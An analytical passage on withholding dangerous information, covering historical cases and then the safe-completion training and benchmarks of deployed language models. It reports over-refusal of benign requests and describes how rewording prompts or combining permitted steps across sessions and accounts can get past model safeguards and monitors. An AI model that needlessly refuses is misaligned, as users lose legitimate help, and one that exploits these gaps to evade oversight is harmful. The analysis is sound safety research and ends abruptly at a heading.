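The best argument against telling users is that a misuser can learn from the notice where the gap is. Suppose the baker publishes a twenty-line recipe and leaves out the spice mix without saying so. A rival may bake several disappointing cakes before suspecting the recipe. If the baker mentions that the mix is missing, the rival can start working on it at once. A false quantity would protect the secret even better, because the rival would not know which of the twenty lines to doubt.

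This advantage is limited to the time the rival wastes. Like the protection from coarsening, it matters most when each attempt is slow or expensive. It also depends on the misuser trusting the answer. Once people know that a model sometimes deceives them about sensitive topics, a determined misuser will check everything, but less suspicious honest users will still be misled. If the danger is great enough that even a few wasted weeks would matter, the developer can refuse the whole topic without lying to anyone.

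Secret alterations also make the unaltered answers less useful. If a model secretly changes one answer in a hundred, a careful user has to check all hundred, whereas if it marks the one it has cut, the user has to look elsewhere only for that one. Marking cuts also lets outsiders check whether a developer's stated policy is working, which users of the age data could not do.

How much a notice reveals depends on its wording and on when it appears. A notice that appears only when the model has removed something dangerous can leak information, just as a refusal can if the decision to refuse depends on the secret. A developer can avoid this by attaching the same notice to every answer on a restricted topic. But that notice is easy to ignore, and an honest user can't learn from it whether a particular answer is missing anything.

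A more specific notice is more useful to both kinds of user, so the developer should include only as much detail as honest users need to protect themselves. The baker could write that the list omits some ingredients. The customer would then know to ask about nuts, but a rival who has tasted the cake would learn nothing new, because the taste already shows that it contains more than flour, eggs, butter and sugar.

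## Redacted research and partial security warnings

People who discover something dangerous sometimes announce it but withhold the details. Such an announcement resembles a labelled partial answer, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. Cases since 1945 show how readers used that knowledge and whether the people who needed protection got it in time.

### The Smyth Report

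On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a book-length account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist who had worked on the project, wrote it at the request of General Leslie Groves, the project's head. Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to debate what to do with the bomb. Groves also wanted to show the project's scientists how much they could now say in public, so that nobody would say more.

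Groves and his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, set rules for what Smyth could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest, and keeping it secret had to offer little protection. A fact met this second requirement if it had no real bearing on making bombs, if competent scientists already knew it or could work it out from public science once they knew that the project had succeeded, or if about 15 scientists could discover it in a college laboratory within a year.

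These rules judge a detail more by how long a capable rival would need to find it than by how technical it looks. Smyth therefore explained a lot of the physics but wrote little about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and left out the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

President Truman approved the release. The bombing had already shown physicists everywhere that such a weapon was possible. A Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The book probably helped Soviet scientists by confirming which approaches had worked, but spies had already sent them far more detail, so it is hard to say how much time it saved them before their first test in 1949.

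Deleting one sentence from the text seems to have backfired. The sentence, about a difficulty in running reactors, appeared in the first printing but not in the edition that went on sale a few weeks later. Soviet readers noticed the deletion, which suggested to them that the sentence was important.

The spies also reported the principle behind the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union, America's main rival. American officials hid it from their own citizens for six years, until it came up at the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for passing secrets to the Soviets.

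### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent one to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both teams, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

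In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise. The journals' editors were willing to make the cuts if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

Nobody found a way to share the details only with those who had a good claim to them. These recipients were spread across dozens of countries and included vaccine makers, health ministries, and laboratories that monitored the virus for dangerous changes. Someone would have had to decide who qualified and what to do if a recipient passed the details on, which was likely to happen with hundreds of recipients.

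The plan also faced legal obstacles. Export controls restrict sending sensitive technical information abroad, but they generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish. If the journals had cut the details, those details could have lost the exemption, and a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt might have needed a licence to receive them. If a US agency had kept the full papers, journalists and others could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Classifying the papers would have blocked such requests, but it would also have kept the papers from most of the foreign scientists the plan was meant to serve.

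Such research depends on samples supplied by countries where the virus was spreading. Indonesia had already stopped sharing its samples once because it received so little in return, and in 2011 the members of the World Health Organization had agreed on fairer terms. Withholding the findings from these countries would have put that agreement at risk. Statistical offices similarly need to keep their respondents' trust because they depend on them for data.

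The attempt at secrecy also came late. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September, and reviewers already had copies of both papers.

Twenty-two experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded in February 2012 that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full. The US board met again in late March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision clarified that his virus had not killed any ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials had also briefed the board privately on the benefits and risks, and there was still no way to share the details selectively. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

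*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board first asked for cuts. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

Redaction was a poor choice here because honest users and misusers wanted the same information. A laboratory that watches for dangerous changes needs to know which changes are dangerous, and those were the details the board wanted to remove. Without a way to get those details, laboratories would have learned of a threat from the redacted papers but not how to recognise it.

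### The botulinum sequence

In 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, from a baby with botulism. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins would not stop it. Journals normally require authors to put new gene sequences in a public database, but the team consulted federal agencies and decided to withhold this sequence until an antitoxin existed. The editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed and published the report without it.

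A gene sequence is, in principle, a good kind of fact to withhold. It is long and largely arbitrary, so a rival can't work it out from general knowledge, and most readers of the paper didn't need it. The secrecy was also temporary. Once doctors could treat the poisoning, the sequence would be much less dangerous, and other scientists could have it.

After other laboratories obtained the bacterium, government scientists published its genome around the end of 2014. In 2015 a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an antitoxin already in use neutralised the toxin, so the defence that Arnon and colleagues were waiting for had existed all along.

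Withholding the sequence was still reasonable, given what they knew in 2013, but the secrecy made it harder for others to check whether it was necessary. If a holder promises to release a secret once a defence exists, someone outside the original team has to be able to look for that defence, which requires access to whatever it has to stop. A fixed review date would also help, because without one the secrecy can continue just because nobody has checked whether a defence exists.

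### The DNS flaw

Software companies often set a date for publishing the details of a security flaw. They learn of the flaw privately, prepare a repair, and let the finder publish after users have had time to install it.

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System, which converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a fake version of their bank's site. Kaminsky told the main software makers, whose engineers met in secret at Microsoft in March. The makers released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public, and promised to explain it at a conference on 6 August.

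The engineers had chosen a repair that would block many similar attacks, so studying it did not directly reveal the flaw. This worked for 13 days, until Thomas Dullien, a researcher who did not specialise in the system, published a guess at the flaw on 21 July. Staff at the security company Matasano, who already knew the details, then posted an explanation that confirmed his guess. They soon took it down, but others had already copied it. Two days later, anyone could download a working attack.

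Kaminsky had put a test online so that people could check whether they were still at risk. In the first few days after the announcement, 86% of those who used it were at risk, and by 24 July the figure had fallen to 52%. People who ran the test were probably more alert than average, so the overall share at risk may have been higher. The 13 days gave many people time to protect themselves, but about half of those who checked were still exposed when the attack became public.

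Dullien did not need any leaked details to make his guess. He knew that a familiar system had a serious flaw, that an expert had found it, and that the repair made one general kind of attack harder. That was enough to make a few evenings' work worthwhile for someone with the right skills.

### Repairs before publication

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. In 2023 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, working at Microsoft and with several partners, found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of harmful proteins that the software often missed. They told the software's makers and the US government in confidence, and published nothing until the makers had improved their programs.

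The researchers published an early account in December 2024 and the final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. They had tested the programs on more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins. After the repairs, the programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. They did all of this on computers without making any of the proteins, so they could only estimate how many variants would have been harmful.

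The paper describes the problem, the repairs and the overall results, but leaves out the variants and some of the code. Scientists who want these have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which reviews each request. The researchers gave money to keep this service running and agreed on how to relax the restrictions if the material becomes less dangerous.

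In 2012, nobody could devise an arrangement like this for the bird flu papers. The task was easier here because the main defenders were a fairly small number of companies that make DNA or screening software, and they could get what they needed before most people knew there was a problem. The researchers also had two years to plan, whereas the board reviewing the flu research had two finished papers and journals that wanted to publish soon.

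### Proving a result without showing it

Withholding the details of a discovery makes it hard for others to check that the discovery is real. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a way to convince people that a statement is true without telling them anything else.

Suppose a baker insists that two jars of flour are different, but they look identical to a customer. The customer hides the jars, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and asks the baker whether they were swapped. If the flours were the same, the baker could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the customer can be almost certain that the flours differ. But the customer still doesn't know how to tell them apart, because each answer was something the customer already knew. Users likewise learn nothing from an auditor's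 refusals if they could have predicted them.

In modern proofs of this kind, the person with the secret publishes a file that anyone can check by computer, without a conversation. By 2020 researchers at the security company Trail of Bits were proposing to use such proofs to show that software had a flaw without revealing how to exploit it.

In March 2026, researchers at Google applied the idea to encryption. They estimated that a future quantum computer could break one widely used kind with about a twentieth of the hardware earlier estimates implied. They discussed the release with the US government, published the estimate, and kept the design of the computation secret. They also published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a design of the stated size that gave correct answers on a set of test problems. Other parts of the estimate, such as the hardware's reliability, rested on ordinary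 published assumptions.

Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the program that defines a correct answer as well as the mathematics. In April, staff at Trail of Bits found mistakes in Google's program and used them to produce a valid-looking proof of an even better design, which did not exist. Google corrected the program, and its own result still held.

These proofs also work only for claims that a computer can check. Fouchier could not have used one to prove that his virus spread between ferrets, because a computer could not have checked whether his laboratory's measurements were accurate.

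### Who acts on a bare warning

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that something is possible, which can be an idea hazard. Knowing that it is possible can lead defenders to act, but also rivals to start looking for it. An example with invented numbers shows when such a warning does more good than harm.

Suppose a criminal gang is deciding whether to search for a certain attack on banks. The search would cost $1 million, and if the attack exists, the gang would have an even chance of finding it and making $10 million. If the gang thinks the attack exists with probability *p*, it can expect to make *p* × 0.5 × $10 million, which is more than the search costs when *p* is above 20%.

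A bank would lose $10 million if the attack existed and the bank had not upgraded its systems. If the upgrade costs $3 million, it is worth buying when *p*, the probability that the attack exists, is above 30%. Any warning that persuades the bank to upgrade will therefore also persuade the gang, if both believe it equally. If the upgrade costs only $1 million, the bank should buy it when *p* is above 10%. A warning that leaves everyone 15% sure that the attack exists would then lead the bank to protect itself without persuading the gang to start work.

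Partial warnings therefore work best when the defence is easy to adopt. Installing the DNS patch took most people very little effort, so a vague warning from a respected expert was enough to persuade many of them to do it.

A proof matters most when people would otherwise doubt the warning. If an unknown researcher could raise *p* only to 5%, neither the bank nor the gang would act without a proof, but both would act with one. If a government agency had raised *p* to 80%, both would already have acted, and a proof wouldn't change either decision.

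### The encryption warnings of December 2026

The most important recent case began in the summer of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. One of the agencies they told was the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. Officials asked the companies to pause this work, partly because they feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three paused.

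The public heard nothing official until 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It told them to find and remove several older methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

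A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not say which methods the discovery affected or whether it involved quantum computers. The centre had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

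Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, but VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

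#### Reading the guidance for clues

Outsiders began guessing immediately. On the day of the warning, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda compared the methods the NSA wanted removed with those it would accept temporarily. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that one widely used family of methods was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

The security engineer Ryan Hurst was less sure. He points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the same stopgaps, so he would have expected them with or without a new attack.

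Valsorda's argument is the same as the one behind simulatable auditing. If the NSA had written its list before it knew of the discovery, and had not changed it since, nobody could use the list to work out what the discovery was. But advice that responds to a secret almost always reveals something about it, and Valsorda also noticed a real change. The agency now accepted a popular combination of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, which suggested that it was in a great hurry.

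Other experts thought the public evidence fitted several explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite described three, two of which concerned better ways to use or build quantum computers. He saw no public evidence for choosing between them.

People who knew more could not settle the question. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that, as he understands it, they had promised to keep the secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. But he notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier had passed on the name of one supposedly broken method after hearing it from a source Schneier considered reliable. As of 6 December, no official had confirmed that name or any other.

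#### What the warning did for defenders

The warning was useful because a defence already existed. The companies say that the new standards rest on different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses, so an engineer can install them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) advised ordinary users only to keep their software up to date. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

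An organisation with a thousand old systems has a harder problem, because it can't replace them all at once and doesn't know which to replace first. The official deadlines did not help much. Britain kept its target of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew what the weaknesses were, brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. An outsider could reasonably take the change as a better guide to the danger than the official statements.

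The lack of detail also caused confusion. Soghoian reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the discovery affected both main kinds of encryption used on the web. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) describes how Prince soon walked back his warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which could cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline.

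Waiting since the summer also had a drawback. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and upgrading in December would not protect any message they recorded in September. But a warning in the summer would have given rivals longer to search before anyone could finish upgrading.

Secrecy may not last long in this case, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. Other laboratories with similar models could presumably do the same, especially now that they know there is something to find. The withheld details are general mathematical truths, so unlike the botulinum sequence, they can be discovered without a sample. The companies seem to expect this, since they noted that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

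#### A discovery published in full

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published in full a different discovery about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When* that the company first shared the findings privately in November. Outside cryptographers quickly published an assessment, and Soghoian says they found the work interesting but no threat to encryption currently in use.

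Full publication let independent experts correct an alarming impression within days, which nobody could do for the secret discovery. But publishing the attack was also much safer, because it was theoretical and required a quantum computer that nobody has. The comparison therefore doesn't show that both should have been published.

It also matters who makes these decisions. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, so it may sometimes benefit from a weakness that everyone else would want repaired. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses. Nobody outside the government can tell, and he argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions. The NSA may soon gain more control, as it is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limits on commercial users' use of AI for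 cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the announcement guide others? | Did defenders get what they needed? | How long did the withholding last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report | Probably a little | There was no defence, but citizens could follow the debate | Six years for the Nagasaki principle, though spies had already sent it |
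| Bird flu papers | No known case | Only after full publication | About six months |
| Botulinum sequence | No known case | Not at first, though an antitoxin existed | Just over a year |
| DNS flaw | Yes | Yes, but about half had not used it in time | 13 days of a planned 29 |
| DNA screening | No known case | Yes, before publication | Since 2023, with no fixed end |
| Google's quantum estimate | Unknown | A reason to hurry, with replacements available | No end date announced |
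| December 2026 warnings | It prompted guesses the same day | A replacement, but no order of priority | Since the summer, with no end date |

The details of the DNS flaw became public soonest because anyone with the right skills could look for the flaw and test a guess on their own computer. The bird flu and botulinum details were harder to guess, and misusing them would also have required a laboratory. AI models can now do much of the work of finding a software flaw and testing guesses about it, so a company that plans to give its users 29 days to repair one should not count on even 13 days before the details become public.

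Defenders did best when they could use a fix without understanding the flaw. Useful and harmful information are easiest to separate in such cases, because the holder can withhold the flaw and still give defenders everything they need. Withholding the dangerous details failed for the bird flu papers because defenders needed those same details as warning signs.

These cases can't show how often partial disclosure works. If someone made a dangerous discovery and kept it secret, it would not appear in the table. No one can know what would have happened if the holders had published everything at once. The bird flu papers have been public since 2012, and nobody is known to have misused them, but serious misuse is so rare that this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

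## Partial answers in deployed language models

The people who held back the bird flu details and the DNS flaw had weeks to decide what to leave out, but a language model has to decide in seconds, for anyone who asks. OpenAI began training its models to give partial answers with GPT-5 in August 2025, and has published the method and its test results.

### How safe-completion training works

Yuan and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, train a model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples. To create them, the developers give a model a sensitive question and the company's written policy on the subject, which it consults before answering. Another model removes answers that break the policy. The developers then train the new model on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, but without the policy attached, so the model has to learn what the policy says.

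The examples teach the model to choose one of three kinds of response:

- A direct answer, if the question is harmless.
- A safe completion, if the policy restricts the subject without forbidding it. This gives general guidance but no operational detail.
- A refusal with redirection, if even part of an answer would be unsafe. This gives a brief reason and suggests something else that might help.

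The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI's earlier method based the score on whether the model had been right to refuse. The new one uses two grading models. One gives a safety score *s*, which is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 if it breaks the policy severely or definitely, and something in between if the violation is slight or borderline. The other gives a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a useful alternative. The reward is

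*r* = *h* × *s*

### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model how the magician's cabinet trick works, and the policy protects the secret that the trick uses twins. The table gives invented scores for three possible answers.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, and recommends a book on the psychology of magic | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Says that the audience makes an assumption early on and never checks it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
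| Explains everything, including the twins | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The general answer ranks first because it scores fairly well on both measures, while each of the others scores badly on one. It would outrank the refusal with any safety score above 1/3.

In the earlier risk-utility calculation, a cautious developer could raise *k*, the utility it would give up to avoid one unit of risk. This formula has no such setting, so a developer who wants more caution has to make the safety grader stricter.

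The formula also sets no limit on risk. If the grader gave the full explanation a safety score of 0.5, as a borderline violation, its reward would be 0.5, which is still higher than the general answer's. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to make the model as helpful as possible within the limits of the policy, but under their formula, extra helpfulness can make up for a small violation in borderline answers.

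A further weakness is that the reward can't fall below zero. If an answer that would help a shoplifter and one that would help start an epidemic are both definite violations, both earn zero, the same as a useless refusal. Suppose it is uncertain whether the grader will give the full explanation a safety score of 1 or 0. If the only alternative is the refusal, the full explanation has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of passing is above 20%. If the general answer is also available, that chance has to be above 48%. A good partial answer therefore raises the threshold, but the full explanation can still have the higher expected reward when a serious violation is about as likely as not. Real training is less exact, and OpenAI has other safeguards for the most dangerous subjects.

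### What counts as too much help

OpenAI also changed the threshold in its policy on illicit behaviour to "meaningful facilitation". An answer is now unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, whether through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. For example, if someone asks for the most effective methods of stealing cars, the model may give only a broad overview of well-known ones. An overview that doesn't rank the methods also avoids the attention hazard of pointing out the best.

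Like Dalenius's definition of disclosure, this threshold is based on the difference an answer makes, but small differences don't count. To apply it, someone still has to judge what the user could have done without the answer.

Intent still counts if the user states it. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a refusal, even to a general question that the model would normally answer. A malicious user can avoid the refusal by not mentioning the plan, but then gets only what is safe to tell anyone under the policy.

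### OpenAI's own tests

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit acts. A model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. The models under test answered every prompt four times, and graders marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

The researchers compared two pairs of models. The first was a pair of experimental models that differed only in whether OpenAI had trained them to refuse or to give safe completions. The second was a pair of released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in design, data and general ability. The experimental pair is therefore better evidence about the training method.

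In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. Safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same. In the product comparison, GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than the other product's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a full point. Much of that gain may have come from better refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. The dual-use result is more relevant to graded disclosure, and the gain in helpfulness there was small.

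One exception was malicious prompts about illicit acts, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. A model trained to say something useful will sometimes say too much where the older model would have refused.

#### Biology

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

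A grader that did not see OpenAI's policy rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so a model could lower its share of serious failures just by adding many mild ones. But GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3 in total, so the number of moderately or highly harmful ones must have fallen by at least 65%. It is unclear how much of that drop came from the new training, since the two products differ in many ways.

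#### Human reviewers

Yuan and colleagues also gave human reviewers 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, each with one answer from each model in a pair. Three to five people judged each comparison without knowing which model had written which answer.

| | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
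| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Between the products, that share differed by half.

The human reviewers' preference for the safe-completion models is the most convincing result in the paper, because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. In the main tests, OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models to follow it and used it to grade them. A model could therefore score better by learning the policy more thoroughly, even if the policy was too strict or too permissive.

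But Yuan and colleagues chose the reviewers for their record on general professional tasks, and do not describe them as experts in the subjects of the prompts. Most people can recognise a refusal or a full set of instructions, but a reviewer needs much more knowledge of the subject to notice that a general-looking answer contains the one fact a capable misuser was missing.

The tests measured how harmful the answers looked, not how much they would have helped, because nobody tried to use them. The reward and the test scores also apply to one answer at a time, so each of the three harmless answers about the secret number from 1 to 8 could earn a high reward, although together they reveal the number.

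### A vaguer answer or a different one

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from several companies on 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious prompt about the same task. Like OpenAI, the researchers calculated scores by multiplying safety by helpfulness, but they counted each answer as either safe or unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest on the dual-use prompts, with 0.63 out of 1, and the average was 0.48.

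When a model safely answered both the benign and the dual-use versions of a task, the dual-use answer scored 0.04 lower on average, so caution made safe answers only slightly less useful. The low averages came mainly from unsafe answers, which scored zero.

The researchers also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. Outright refusals were very rare.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Share of these judged unsafe |
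|---|---|---|
| A general answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| A concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54% | 19% |
| A direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

The general answers did no better than the direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an abstract answer can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. To see how the first two types differ, suppose someone asks how to make a woman vanish from a cabinet. "The trick needs a second person" is a general answer that gives away the secret. A detailed lesson on holding an audience's attention is concrete and useful, but it answers a different question.

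This result doesn't prove that general answers are more dangerous than reframed ones, because models may give general answers mostly to riskier questions. A fairer test would have the same model answer the same question in each way. Still, we would expect this result if many of the prompts involved idea hazards, which remain dangerous even without the details.

The result also distinguishes two things that people call partial answers. One is the full answer with details removed, which is a garbling in Blackwell's sense and can't be worth more than the full answer to anyone who uses information well. The other is a substitute, which may contain useful material that the full answer lacked. Both can get a 3 on OpenAI's helpfulness scale. A substitute suits someone who cares about the purpose behind the question, such as a performer who wants a better act, but is no use to a theatre designer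 who needs to know how many hidden doors to build.

#### Rewording, and knowing better

Uppaal and colleagues also put each dual-use question to the models in five different wordings. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the questions and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, safety depended on the wording, so a user who got a safe answer could get an unsafe one by rephrasing the question. Safe-completion training was meant to reduce this dependence on wording but has not eliminated it.

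The researchers then gave each model the prompts that had led to unsafe answers and asked what sort of response would be appropriate. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they had just given an unsafe answer.

That second kind of failure is a particular problem for partial answers, because the model has to stay within the limit throughout the response, whereas a refusal can end after one sentence.

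These figures warrant caution, partly because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and both were among the models tested. On dual-use prompts, the grader's harm ratings also differed from those of human annotators by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 58% and 19% is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

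### Scales for measuring how much an answer gives away

A test that counts only refusals doesn't distinguish partial answers from full ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead uses five categories: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no real response. A partially compliant answer addresses the task but openly leaves out something substantial. The researchers, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks. The tasks came in matching sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the protein or its source was.

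About 53% of the responses complied fully, 16% complied partially and 29% were direct refusals. Half of the 18 leading models seldom refused dual-use tasks but often gave partial answers to them, a pattern that a count of refusals would not show.

Partial answers and indirect refusals together made up 18% of the models' responses to benign tasks but only 13.5% of their responses to dual-use tasks, where partial answers might be most useful. Weidener and colleagues suggest that models switch from hedging to refusing as the risk rises. As a result, the models gave some users incomplete answers to harmless requests for no good reason and refused some dual-use requests outright.

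Weidener and colleagues also rank models by how much more often they refuse dual-use tasks than benign ones. This measure treats refusal as the right response to a dual-use task, although the prompts describe legitimate research. A model that gave a careful partial answer to every such task would score poorly.

Other studies have used different scales. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) graded biomedical answers on four levels and found partial technical detail far more often than complete procedures. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tested models that take both images and text, found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions most often, but only 7.9% of the time on average. That is hard to reconcile with OpenSafeIntent, where three-quarters of the answers to dual-use prompts were general or reframed. Different definitions and prompts probably explain much of the gap, and DUAL-Bench is also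 older.

All such scales are poor at measuring what matters most, whether the missing part is the part a misuser needs. A scale that measures completeness would give the same grade to a cake recipe without the oven temperature and one without the secret spice mix, although only the second omission would delay a rival baker. OpenAI's severity scale comes closer to measuring this because it combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, but the grader has to guess both from the text.

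### What the companies do now

OpenAI still uses safe completions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses the rate of safe completion as its main measure of how the model handles difficult requests. It reports these results for biology, measured on the models' responses alone, without the monitors that OpenAI adds for the public:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
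|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to severe-risk prompts | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe answers to dual-use prompts | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign prompts not needlessly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of unsafe answers to dual-use biology prompts fell from 8.9% to 3%, while needless refusals of benign ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In biology, then, OpenAI accepted slightly more refusals in return for more safety. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the newer model as better at both safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals, which may be true across all subjects.

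The table doesn't show how useful the dual-use answers were. A model that refused every dual-use prompt would score 100% on the second row, and the third row would not reveal the refusals. The 2025 paper reported helpfulness for dual-use prompts separately. The same figure for GPT-6 Astra would show whether it gives good partial answers or just refuses more often.

One of OpenAI's capability tests, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, gives a hint of how much GPT-6 Astra withholds. The model scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal and safe completion counts as correct. It therefore refused or held something back on about 16 of the 60 questions, but the system card does not give separate figures for refusals and safe completions.

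#### Filters around the model

OpenAI supplements the model's own judgement with two monitors. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes those that do to a second model, which can block responses it classifies as too risky. These monitors also restrict some dual-use help that the model itself would give. OpenAI can apply a stricter boundary to accounts it considers high-risk, and vetted users can get more detail.

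GPT-6 Astra therefore combines a graded system with a binary one. The model may write a careful partial answer, which the monitor then either lets through or blocks.

OpenAI acknowledges that users can combine permitted steps across sessions and accounts into something harmful. In biology, it assumes that a malicious novice would need repeated help with many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow them down. OpenAI has also been improving its safeguards' ability to take several conversations into account. One of its tests gives an attacker many attempts, and the model passes only if none produces unsafe help. This is a demanding test of whether the model keeps refusing unsafe help, but a model could still pass if its answers were each acceptable but dangerous when combined.

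#### Anthropic and Google

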